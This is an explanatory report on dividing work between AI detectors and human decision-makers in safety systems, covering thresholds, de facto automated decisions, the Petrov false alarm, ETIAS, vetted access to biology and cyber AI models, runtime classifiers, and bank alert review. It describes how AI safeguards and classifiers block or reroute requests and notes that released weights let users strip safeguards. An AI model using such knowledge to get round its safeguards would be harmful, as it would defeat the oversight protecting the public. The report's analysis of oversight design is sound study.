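# Separating AI Detection from Human Decisions in High-Stakes Safety Systems

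## What does it mean for AI to detect and people to decide?

Many organisations that guard against rare but serious harm divide the work between software and people. An AI system checks a large number of cases, such as medical scans, bank transfers, camera images, chatbot conversations or orders for synthetic DNA, and flags the few that look dangerous. People then decide what to do about them. This lets the organisation check every case, which staff could not do alone, while keeping a person in charge of the choices that matter.

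The AI system is the detector, and a flag is its output indicating that a case needs attention. A decision is a choice about what to do with the case, made by someone with the authority to choose otherwise. If a person reviews every flag but can in practice only confirm them, that person has not made a decision.

### From signal to action

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector for head CT scans as a worked example. When a patient is scanned in an emergency department after a fall, for instance, the detector highlights regions of the image that may show acute bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage.

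A scanner and its operator produce the scan, which is the signal, or raw evidence about the case. The detector uses the signal to compute a score, a number that expresses how risky the case looks. If the detector is well calibrated, a predicted risk of 1% means that about one in every 100 people with that score will have the condition (*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, 2026). Other detectors only rank cases, so a score of 0.8 from one of them does not mean an 80% chance of having the condition.

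The detector then flags the case if its score reaches a set threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which deals with filters for language models, gives the usual rule. For a case x with score s(x) and a threshold τ, the output is 1 if s(x) ≥ τ and 0 if s(x) < τ. Software makes the comparison, but somebody at the vendor or the hospital chose τ before this patient arrived. The flag carries less information than the score, so unless the screen also shows the score, the person reading it can't tell a scan that barely reached the threshold from one that cleared it by a wide margin.

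A radiologist then reviews the scan by reading the images, comparing them with the patient's history and forming a view. Review and decision are separate steps even when one person does both within a minute, and in many organisations the reviewer only passes cases to somebody else. Here an emergency clinician might decide whether to operate, observe or discharge. Action is the last step, when a surgical team operates or a bank's payment software blocks a transfer.

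If a radiologist also reads the scans that score below the AI's threshold, the flag changes only the order in which scans are read. If nobody reads them, the threshold alone determines the outcome of those cases.

Other people monitor the detector rather than the patient. In the example from Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers look for drift, a change in the detector's performance over time. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A radiologist who spots a false alarm and corrects the report takes these steps for one patient, while a governance committee that restricts the tool to certain groups of patients takes them for all patients. "A human decides" can therefore refer to a choice about a case or about the detector, and a hospital may handle one well and the other badly.

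### Four roles for a detector

How much a flag does by itself depends on the role the organisation has given the detector. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and carrying the action out. They also set out ten levels of automation for selecting decisions, reprinted in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019). At level 1 the computer offers no help with the choice, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Four roles, which match these levels only approximately, cover most of the range, and a bank's fraud detector could fill any of them.

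| Role | What the fraud detector does with a suspicious transfer | If no person does anything | Nearest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows an analyst the score or flag | The flag has no effect | 1 |
| Recommending | Proposes that the analyst refuse the transfer | The proposal has no effect | 2 to 5 |
| Setting a default outcome | Schedules a refusal that an analyst can cancel within an hour | The bank refuses the transfer | 6 |
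| Acting | Refuses the transfer, and may or may not tell an analyst | The refusal has already happened | 7 to 10 |

The important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If an analyst doesn't respond because they are busy or away, the computer therefore acts at level 6 but not at level 5, even if the screen, the analyst and the suggestion are the same.

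Writers on oversight more often describe the person's position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who watches and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Usage varies, and in *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) refer instead to a "human in command" who keeps ultimate authority over the system. These labels describe a person's official position, which can differ a good deal from their influence on the outcome.

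### When the flag is already the decision

A de facto decision is a detector output that settles the outcome in practice, because reviewers almost never depart from it or because nobody reviews the case.

Suppose two banks use the same fraud detector with the same threshold, and each receives a flag on a 6,000-euro transfer from an elderly customer to a new payee abroad. At the first bank, the analyst has twenty such cases a day. The analyst calls the customer, learns that the money is a deposit on a flat the customer has visited, and releases the transfer. Analysts there release about four in ten flagged transfers. At the second bank, the analyst has three hundred cases a shift, cannot see the customer's history, and needs a manager's signature to release a transfer but not to refuse one. The analyst refuses the transfer, as analysts there do with all but one or two flagged transfers in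 a thousand. Both banks could truthfully tell a regulator that a person reviews every flag, but the flag informs the analyst's decision at the first bank and effectively determines it at the second.

The second bank is realistic. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a bank employee uses an AI credit assessment to decide on a loan, and cites a warning that such people often "rubber stamp" the prepared answer because they lack time, context or skills. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some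 local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

The same paper discusses the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, and the EDPS reports a concern that it was becoming "a de facto automated decision-maker". The evidence is weaker than in the Polish case because officers agreed with the tool less consistently, and they may have thought it through before agreeing. The paper still advises organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously if operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and to build safeguards accordingly. Whether a court would call the result an automated decision is a separate legal question.

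A de facto decision can still be a good one, because the term describes only what determined the outcome. If a detector were nearly always right, sensible reviewers would nearly always follow it.

### Words for the errors

A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flags, such as a healthy patient whose scan sets off the haemorrhage tool. A false negative is a dangerous case that it misses, such as a patient with a bleed. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also sends more healthy patients' scans to the radiologist. Raising it does the reverse. Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, illustrates the trade-off with soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van. Any white van they see may carry explosives or shopping, and no rule for responding to them removes both the risk of missing the attackers and the risk of killing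 civilians.

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags, such as the share of bleeding patients it catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous, such as the share of flagged patients who are bleeding. The two are easy to confuse but can differ widely, often because of the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous. When dangerous cases are very rare, a detector can catch almost all of them and still produce mostly false positives, because even a small share of the many harmless cases can outnumber the dangerous ones.

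Reviewers who examine only flagged cases learn a lot about false positives but almost nothing about false negatives, which stay hidden until harm occurs or someone audits the unflagged cases. Reviewers also make both kinds of error themselves. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task in its own right, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in, and may step in wrongly or too late.

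### Why leave the decision to people?

People may have information that the detector lacks. For AI that screens retinal images for eye damage from diabetes, Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician check the findings against the patient's own account and a physical examination, neither of which is in the image. The argument for review is weaker when the reviewer has nothing extra to go on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical models typically match or beat human experts at prediction in head-to-head comparisons. A tired expert who reviews the same data may well make the result worse. The case for review therefore depends on what else the person can find out, such as by examining the patient or calling the customer.

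In safety work, a false alarm and a missed detection also rarely do equal harm, and a score does not include how much harm each would do. A doctor cannot decide whether to operate from a 30% chance of bleeding alone. The decision also depends on how much an unnecessary operation or a missed bleed would harm this patient. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) explains that a threshold of one half is well founded if the two kinds of error are equally harmful and the prediction model is correctly specified.

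Santoro draws a different conclusion from the fact that the balance between missed threats and false alarms is a matter of values. He argues that commanders should fix that balance in advance through doctrine and rules of engagement, and that operators in the field should watch for systemic failure instead of second-guessing individual calls. He adds that engineers can in principle build the cues soldiers rely on into the model if those cues are systematic enough to guide judgement. This is a good argument against last-second overrides by people who have no more information than the machine, but it is weaker against review when the consequences of an error vary from case to case and there is time to assess them. On Santoro's view, people still make the value judgement, but they make it earlier, when they design the system.

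Someone must also answer for the outcome. An organisation can question, retrain or discipline a person who decided badly, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for the audit trails and decision logs that make this possible. But naming a person provides accountability only if that person could have decided otherwise; if not, they can become a scapegoat. Kandikatla and Radeljić repeat a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to an opaque system take the blame for its failures.

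Finally, the person affected must be able to contest the outcome. A customer whose bank froze a transfer may have a good explanation that the detector never received, and needs to give it to somebody who can change the result. The EDPS checklist therefore includes accessible appeals. An appeal can come after the event, so this reason by itself requires a person at the first decision only when the harm is irreversible, as in a wrongful shooting.

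### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of a person declining to accept a detector's output predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Oko, a network of satellites watching American missile fields. Shortly after midnight, a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled thirty years later in the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov*. Four more launch alerts followed, and the display changed to "missile strike".

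According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the alerts went to the General Staff automatically, but the duty officer, Petrov, had to judge whether an attack was under way. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

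Petrov was able to refuse because he had evidence from outside the detector and knew the detector unusually well. His training had taught him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and the screen showed five. Ground radar had picked up nothing, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes because such radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon. Petrov was a software engineer who, Russia Matters reports, spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko. The military had put the system into service the year before, although it was not fully ready. The clarity of the alert also made him suspicious. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and that he doubted one could have done so under those conditions.

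He also had a little time, between five and ten minutes according to accounts of the incident, and no rule limited how long an officer could think before reporting. The protocol left the decision to the duty officer but required him to base it on the computer readouts, which left him little room to disagree with them. He went against that requirement knowing he might be punished. In a 2016 interview that GBH (2017) published after his death, he said, "If they imprison me, OK," and attributed his choice more to gut feeling than to logic.

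The EDPS paper, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Petrov had all four that night, though his agency came as much from his own nerve as from the rules.

The popular version, in which one man prevented a nuclear war, is overstated. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) interviews Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, who says that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a launch, and according to Podvig, they would have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. In the terms used above, Petrov decided whether to pass a flag on as genuine, but others would have decided whether to retaliate. The default, if nobody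 acted, was that no missile would be launched.

The good result also does not prove that Petrov's reasoning was sound. If the United States had started a war with five missiles, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real warning. He put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and said he was never sure. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that a colleague in his place would have reported the alarm up the chain as real.

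## Where do people decide: before access, during use or afterwards?

People can make decisions in a safety system at any of three points. Pre-access screening checks a person or a request before granting access to something dangerous. Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens, while somebody can still stop it. Post-hoc review checks activity afterwards, so that an organisation can sanction, report or correct it.

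| Position | Time to decide | Evidence available | What people can undo | If no person acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Hours to weeks | Identity, affiliation, past record and stated purpose | A refusal, or access to a hosted service, but not a delivered product or a downloaded model | An applicant who needs approval stays out, though software often admits unflagged ones |
| During use | Seconds, unless the system holds the case | The request or activity itself, sometimes with its history | A block, but not an answer the user has already received | Software blocks the activity, reroutes it or lets it continue |
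| Afterwards | Days to weeks | The full record, including patterns across many cases | A sanction such as a closed account, but often not the harm | The activity stands and nobody faces a sanction |

People who decide later have more evidence but can prevent less harm. A bank investigator can study a year of transfers, but by then the money has usually gone. Someone reviewing an alert from a school's gun-detection cameras has one image and perhaps less than a minute to decide.

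### Before access: biological AI tools and DNA orders

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, for example of new proteins. Some could help a person engineer a more dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers match their checks on users to the risk of the tool and the kind of access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published the framework in January 2026.

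The developer first assigns the tool to one of four risk levels. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new experiments on how variants behave, is at level 4. The developer then chooses whether to release the full model or offer it through an API, which lets people send queries to a model on someone else's computers. Offering an API lowers the requirements for users by one level, because the developer can monitor how people use the tool and block their access. Someone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot recall.

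One example of a level 3 tool is a model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades a patient's immunity. To use it through an API, a researcher must be identifiable and have a link to a relevant institution or group. To download the full model, the researcher also needs a reason to use it, and the developer might hold a video call, inspect a passport or look up the researcher's publications. For a full level 4 model, the developer would also verify a specific project, for instance by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

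Of these checks, Carter and Butchello describe only the one on an email address or phone number as automated. People judge the rest, as one expert interviewed for the framework preferred. Standard signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South, and a person can accept a reasonable explanation for an unfamiliar email domain that a rule would reject. But this discretion could also help a persuasive liar, and small academic groups may not have the staff for it. The framework draws on interviews and a workshop, so it is better evidence of what developers and biosecurity experts find workable than of how many malicious applicants the checks would stop.

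Companies that make synthetic DNA to order already screen customers in a similar way. Software compares each ordered sequence with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds no resemblance, good practice is to check only that the customer belongs to an institution. If it finds one, the provider follows up with the customer. Carter and Butchello report that providers often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than the framework requires even of level 4 users. The software can show that a sequence resembles part of a virus, but a vaccine laboratory and an attacker could order the same sequence, so the provider follows up to try to learn which one the customer is.

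Nobody follows up a sequence that the software fails to flag. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) points out that comparison with known pathogens misses novel designs "by construction", because they don't resemble any known pathogen. Microsoft researchers tested how well DNA screening detects sequences disguised by AI tools. They then restricted access to some of their data and software, which could have helped people design orders that evade the screening.

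### Vetted access to general AI models

AI companies now vet the users of some general-purpose models too. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while access to Mythos 5 is restricted. Anthropic has kept this division in later versions, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that only a set of vetted organisations currently has access to the newest Mythos model. Approving an organisation therefore replaces many later judgements about its individual requests.

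Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Biologists have a separate, invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Access was tighter at first, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave an early Mythos model only to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave the organisations time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models.

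OpenAI gives biologists two routes to its models. Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use its mainline models once they have supplied details about themselves and their intended work. A specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

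OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red, for approved organisations, extends this to the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an individual applying for Blue must have a paid plan and a physical security key before starting identity verification, which includes a government ID check. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

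According to OpenAI's help page, "approval is not automatic". This means that an applicant may be turned down, but it does not guarantee that a person reads every application. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and OpenAI later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Applicants who fail verification can contact support staff, but OpenAI states that support cannot override the result or give details of the checks.

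People can also lose access they already have because of errors in vetting. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to apply again. It apologised but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### The EU travel authorisation system

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visa-free visitors to the Schengen area, such as British and American tourists, to get a €20 authorisation before they travel. It is not yet running, although the EU had planned to start it in the last quarter of 2026. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the official website changed to "currently not in operation". In August, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) called the delay indefinite. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS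 launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reported in mid-October that there was still no confirmed date, and attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch before the end of the year unlikely.

The law nevertheless sets out in detail who would decide what. Most of the detector is record matching rather than machine learning. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), some details of which the EU has since amended, an application goes through these steps:

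1. The central system compares it with EU, Europol and Interpol records, a watchlist, and risk indicators that describe kinds of traveller instead of named people. If nothing matches and the applicant has answered no to the background questions, the system issues the authorisation and no official sees the application.
2. If something matches, staff in a central unit have 12 hours to check whether the record really fits the applicant. If they find that the only match is false, they delete it and the system issues the authorisation.
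3. If the match is real, or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, officials in one member state take over. They can ask for documents and, as a last resort, hold an interview.
4. Those officials issue or refuse the authorisation within 96 hours of the application, or later if they have asked for more information.

How much the national officials decide depends on the type of match. They must refuse an applicant if the Schengen Information System, a shared police and border database, lists the passport as lost or stolen or contains an order to refuse that person entry. In those cases, whoever entered the alert made the important human choice, perhaps years before. The European Parliament and Council prohibited officials from ever deciding automatically on the basis of a match with a risk indicator. Officials must instead assess each applicant individually and record the reasons for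 the decision in the file.

If another member state supplied the data behind the match, its officials have 60 hours to give an opinion. Under the regulation, no reply counts as a positive opinion, while a negative opinion means the responsible state must refuse the application. If Europol doesn't reply, that also counts as a positive opinion, but national officials can overrule its objection if they record why. An overworked office would therefore tend to let travellers through, even when its own data had produced the match. Whether that happens often will only become clear once officials start handling real applications.

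### During use: classifiers that block or reroute

AI companies let software act alone on much of what it detects, because chatbots reply within seconds and a person can't read every request from millions of users first. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 runs classifiers on every user request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. If a classifier fires, the system passes the request to an Opus model, which is less capable in the restricted field, and notifies the user. The system blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

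No person is involved between the request and the response, so the classifier's detection is also the decision, by design. People decided earlier what the classifier should catch and how readily it should trigger, and they can revise those choices between releases. In the system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic explains that the safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but will allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. People made that change to the detector, and it altered the outcome of every later request of that kind.

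The burden falls mainly on legitimate specialists. The classifiers catch a large fraction of the biology queries that could help or harm, in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research for now. Anthropic accepted this burden on researchers because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A virologist with an innocent question can't get the classifier's decision reversed by explaining the purpose, as a bank customer might with an analyst. The virologist can only take the weaker model's answer or seek vetted access. Switching models partway through a study could also affect the results, so IntuitionLabs recommends that researchers log every fallback and repeat important analyses.

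Automatic decisions are reasonable here if wrongly blocking a request leaves the user with a somewhat worse answer and wrongly allowing one could help start an epidemic. The balance is less clear in cybersecurity, where a delay can also do harm because the person asking may be defending a hospital against an ongoing attack. Vetting users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's controls can still block or slow an approved Daybreak user's request, or send it to a fallback model. Separately from these controls, the main model may also decline a request in its own reply.

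Users who believe that OpenAI has wrongly blocked clearly defensive work can send support the error message and the request ID. If a person then looks into it, they are reviewing an automatic decision after it was made. The review may help with the next request, but it comes too late for a defender who needed the answer at once. Some AI companies also have staff review flagged conversations afterwards and may refer a user to the police.

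### Afterwards: how banks investigate alerts

Banks have reviewed payments after the fact on a large scale for decades. Their anti-money-laundering systems look for patterns suggesting that a customer is hiding the proceeds of crime or funding terrorism. The payments have usually gone through by then, whereas fraud detectors stop suspicious transfers.

Suppose the owner of a small café normally deposits about 2,000 euros a week, then starts depositing 9,000 euros in cash every few days and sending most of it abroad. Monitoring software automatically compares the deposits with the account's history and the bank's rules, and raises an alert. An analyst then looks at the account, what the bank learned about the business when it opened the account, and who received the money. The analyst may also ask the owner where the cash came from. If the café has taken on catering for a festival and buys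 its supplies abroad, the analyst closes the alert and records the reason.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the analyst escalates the case. A senior investigator or compliance officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects these reports. US rules have long given banks 30 days to file after they detect the suspicious facts. The report doesn't establish guilt or require anyone to stop the money. Public investigators then decide whether to pursue the case, and the bank decides separately whether to keep the customer.

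Feldman and colleagues say such monitoring is meant to produce signals for people to assess in context. Flagged activity may continue if a review finds it legitimate. Anti-money-laundering frameworks accept that perfect automatic detection isn't possible. A bank's analyst has much better evidence than a chatbot's classifier and far more time to use it.

In the bank model, an analyst in doubt also has a reason to escalate, because a bank can face heavy penalties for missing a suspicious pattern but faces little consequence for one unnecessary report. Banks generally may not tell customers that they have filed a report, so the café owner can't contest it. If nobody opens the alert, the payments stand. Some banks now use AI to clear alerts as well as to raise them, so no analyst reviews the alerts it clears.

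### One design with all three

In *Know Your Scientist*, published in February 2026, Feldman and colleagues adapt the bank model to biological AI tools. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so the companies that host these tools should also ask whether they can trust the user. Their proposal has one tier for before access, one for during use and one for afterwards.

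Tier I applies before access. A researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and role, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate and vouches for it. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them. The host decides which institutions to trust and can demand more of them for riskier models. People make all these judgements, but software could apply the one remaining rule, that the host refuses anyone who is on certain US government lists, such as the sanctions list, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

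Tier II operates during use. Software automatically compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and can place a flagged output on provisional hold, an automatic and reversible stop that lasts until a person has reviewed the output and made a decision. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, and a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose and lets the work continue. If a user who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the mismatch would lead to a deeper inquiry.

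The hold gives the reviewer time that a chatbot company doesn't have. A researcher can usually wait a day for a protein design, which is of little use until somebody makes and tests it in a laboratory. The same delay would be much more disruptive in a live conversation.

Tier III covers a user's past activity. Software adds up signals such as repeated flagged outputs or unusual access patterns, and triggers a review when the total passes a threshold. A person must then decide whether to suspend or revoke access.

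The weak point of Tier II is its reliance on the declared purpose. A careful attacker who wanted to design influenza proteins would declare vaccine work from the start, rather than mitochondrial research, and the reviewer would find that the flagged sequences fitted. The reviewer would then depend on the institution's earlier vetting, or on Tier III detecting something odd over the following months. A novel design that resembles no known pathogen might not trigger a hold at all.

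Relying on institutions also worsens the fairness problem that Carter and Butchello raise. Their framework lets a developer accept a reasonable explanation from someone without the usual credentials, but under *Know Your Scientist* that person must first persuade an institution to take responsibility for them. The advantage is that someone who knows the researcher does the vetting. A university department is better placed than a software company to notice that a project makes no sense.

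Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share a list of users and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that an offender can't move to another platform. If other hosts refuse everyone on the list, one reviewer's decision becomes an automatic refusal everywhere else. That would make justified bans effective, but a researcher banned by mistake would also be turned away from other tools by staff who might never have seen the evidence.

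Hosts could adopt the proposal through their terms of service, without a new law. But it can only cover tools that stay on a host's computers. Once a developer has released a model's weights, users can run it where nobody screens the outputs or records their activity, so the only human decision is the one made before access.

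## How much does the threshold decide before anyone looks?

In most of the systems described so far, people review only the cases that score above a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold therefore chooses, before any case arrives, roughly how many dangerous cases to miss and how many harmless ones to investigate.

### One detector, two thresholds

Suppose a detector checks a million cases, of which 100 are dangerous. At a loose threshold, it flags 95% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). At a strict threshold, it flags 70% of the dangerous cases and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

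| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Dangerous cases that nobody sees | 5 | 30 |

At the loose threshold, precision is 95 / (95 + 9,999), or about 0.9%, so reviewers would open more than a hundred cases for each dangerous one. For a base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the general formula is:

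precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

For half the flags to be right at 95% sensitivity, this detector could flag only about one harmless case in 10,500.

The strict threshold sends reviewers 9,024 fewer cases but misses 25 more dangerous ones. Keeping the loose threshold means about 360 extra reviews for each extra dangerous case flagged. Those reviews would be well worth doing for a company screening orders for smallpox DNA but not for a shop looking for stolen gift cards, even if their detectors were equally accurate.

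### When is a case worth reviewing?

A review is worth its cost if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, r the chance that a reviewer catches the danger if it is there, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the review. The organisation should flag the case when:

p × r × L > c

Dividing by r × L gives p > c / (r × L), so the threshold is c / (r × L). Suppose a bank pays €20 for each review, its analysts catch 80% of the frauds they see, and each catch saves €10,000. The threshold is then 20 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 0.25%, and the bank should review any transfer with more than a one in 400 chance of fraud.

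If the million cases above were this bank's transfers, the 9,024 between the two thresholds would contain 25 frauds, or 0.28%. Reviewing them would cost about €180,000 and catch 20 frauds worth €200,000 in total, so the loose threshold would be slightly better.

This leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they act wrongly. Suppose analysts block 2% of the harmless transfers they review, and each wrongful block costs €1,000, perhaps because a customer loses a deposit on a flat. If w is the chance of wrongful action on a harmless case and H the harm it does, the rule becomes:

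p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × w × H

The threshold doubles to about 0.5%. Reviewing the same 9,024 transfers would now produce about 180 wrongful blocks and a net loss of about €160,000, so the strict setting is better. If each missed case cost €1 million instead of €10,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.005% and the loose setting would be much better.

The bank pays for the reviews, but customers bear much of the harm from a wrongful block, so a bank that counts only its own costs will flag too many transfers. The chance r also isn't fixed, since reviewers with too many cases may catch fewer errors.

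Real values for L can be small. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter from the department's top official, who put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. The savings came from around 7,000 flagged requests that staff had rejected, or at most about £710 per request. If a review cost £20 and caught every fraud, it would pay for itself only on requests with at least a 2.8% chance of being fraudulent. This calculation excludes any fraud the checks deter.

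### The cases below the threshold

The rule needs a true probability for p, so the organisation has to know how often cases at each score turn out to be dangerous. It usually doesn't know this for cases below the threshold.

When the software does not flag a case, the default outcome normally stands. The bank sends the transfer or the DNA company ships the order without anyone reviewing it. In the worked example, software alone settles 99% of cases at the loose threshold and 99.9% at the strict one. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, who study data protection law, call this kind of arrangement multi-stage profiling.

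When an organisation describes its own safeguards, it can overlook the cases its threshold decides without human review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) states that there is "always a human intervention and decision". That is true of the requests the model flags, but the same document compares their payment times with those of requests "approved automatically". Automatic approval benefits an honest claimant, whereas a hospital patient whose scan goes unread suffers if the detector was wrong.

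Unflagged cases also leave a gap in the evidence. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime if released. A model trained to predict those outcomes has data only on the people judges released.

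The outcomes missing from a detector's records are usually those of cases nobody reviewed. Suppose the organisation in the example uses the strict threshold and its reviewers recognise every dangerous case they see. Its records will contain 70 dangerous cases, all flagged, so the detector will appear to have a sensitivity of 100% when it is really 70%. If engineers retrain the detector on those records and treat unreviewed cases as harmless, they will teach it to repeat its 30 misses.

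*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the problem from medical diagnosis, child welfare, policing, financial auditing and content moderation. The problem affects evaluation as much as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

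De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard methods for adjusting a biased sample often fail to correct this, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. These methods typically give extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the unrecorded ones. If reviewers never see a certain kind of case, the data contain no similar cases to weight.

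### Reviewing unflagged cases at random

The direct remedy is to review some cases regardless of their scores. If an organisation reviews a random 1,000 of its 100,000 unflagged cases and finds five dangerous ones, it can estimate that the detector missed about 500. It can then correct its sensitivity figure and add the new cases to the training data.

DWP does something like this in live use. It sends staff a mixture of high-risk requests and a randomly selected control group. It doesn't tell them the risk rating or that the model made the referral, so they can't simply follow the model. In 2024–25, this comparison showed that the model was around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. That is a useful but modest improvement. If 4% of the random requests were fraudulent, about 12% of the flagged ones would be, so most flagged requests would still come from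 honest people.

The department also compared groups of claimants. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the model referred too many non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and over, and DWP has said it will retrain the model. But the published comparison uses outcomes only for flagged requests, so it can show that the model flags a group too readily, but not that it misses more fraud in one group than in another. A large enough random sample could show both.

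Random review works much less well when danger is very rare. At the strict threshold in the worked example, 30 of the 998,930 unflagged cases are dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.3 of them on average, so reviewers would most likely find none. Finding none would still be compatible with about 300 missed cases.

An organisation can find more dangerous cases with the same number of reviews by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. If it reviewed a random tenth of the 9,024 cases between the two thresholds, it would find two or three dangerous ones on average, and could count each as ten when estimating the total. It would still need to review some of the lowest-scoring cases, because the detector may give a new kind of threat a very low score.

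### Breast-screening trials

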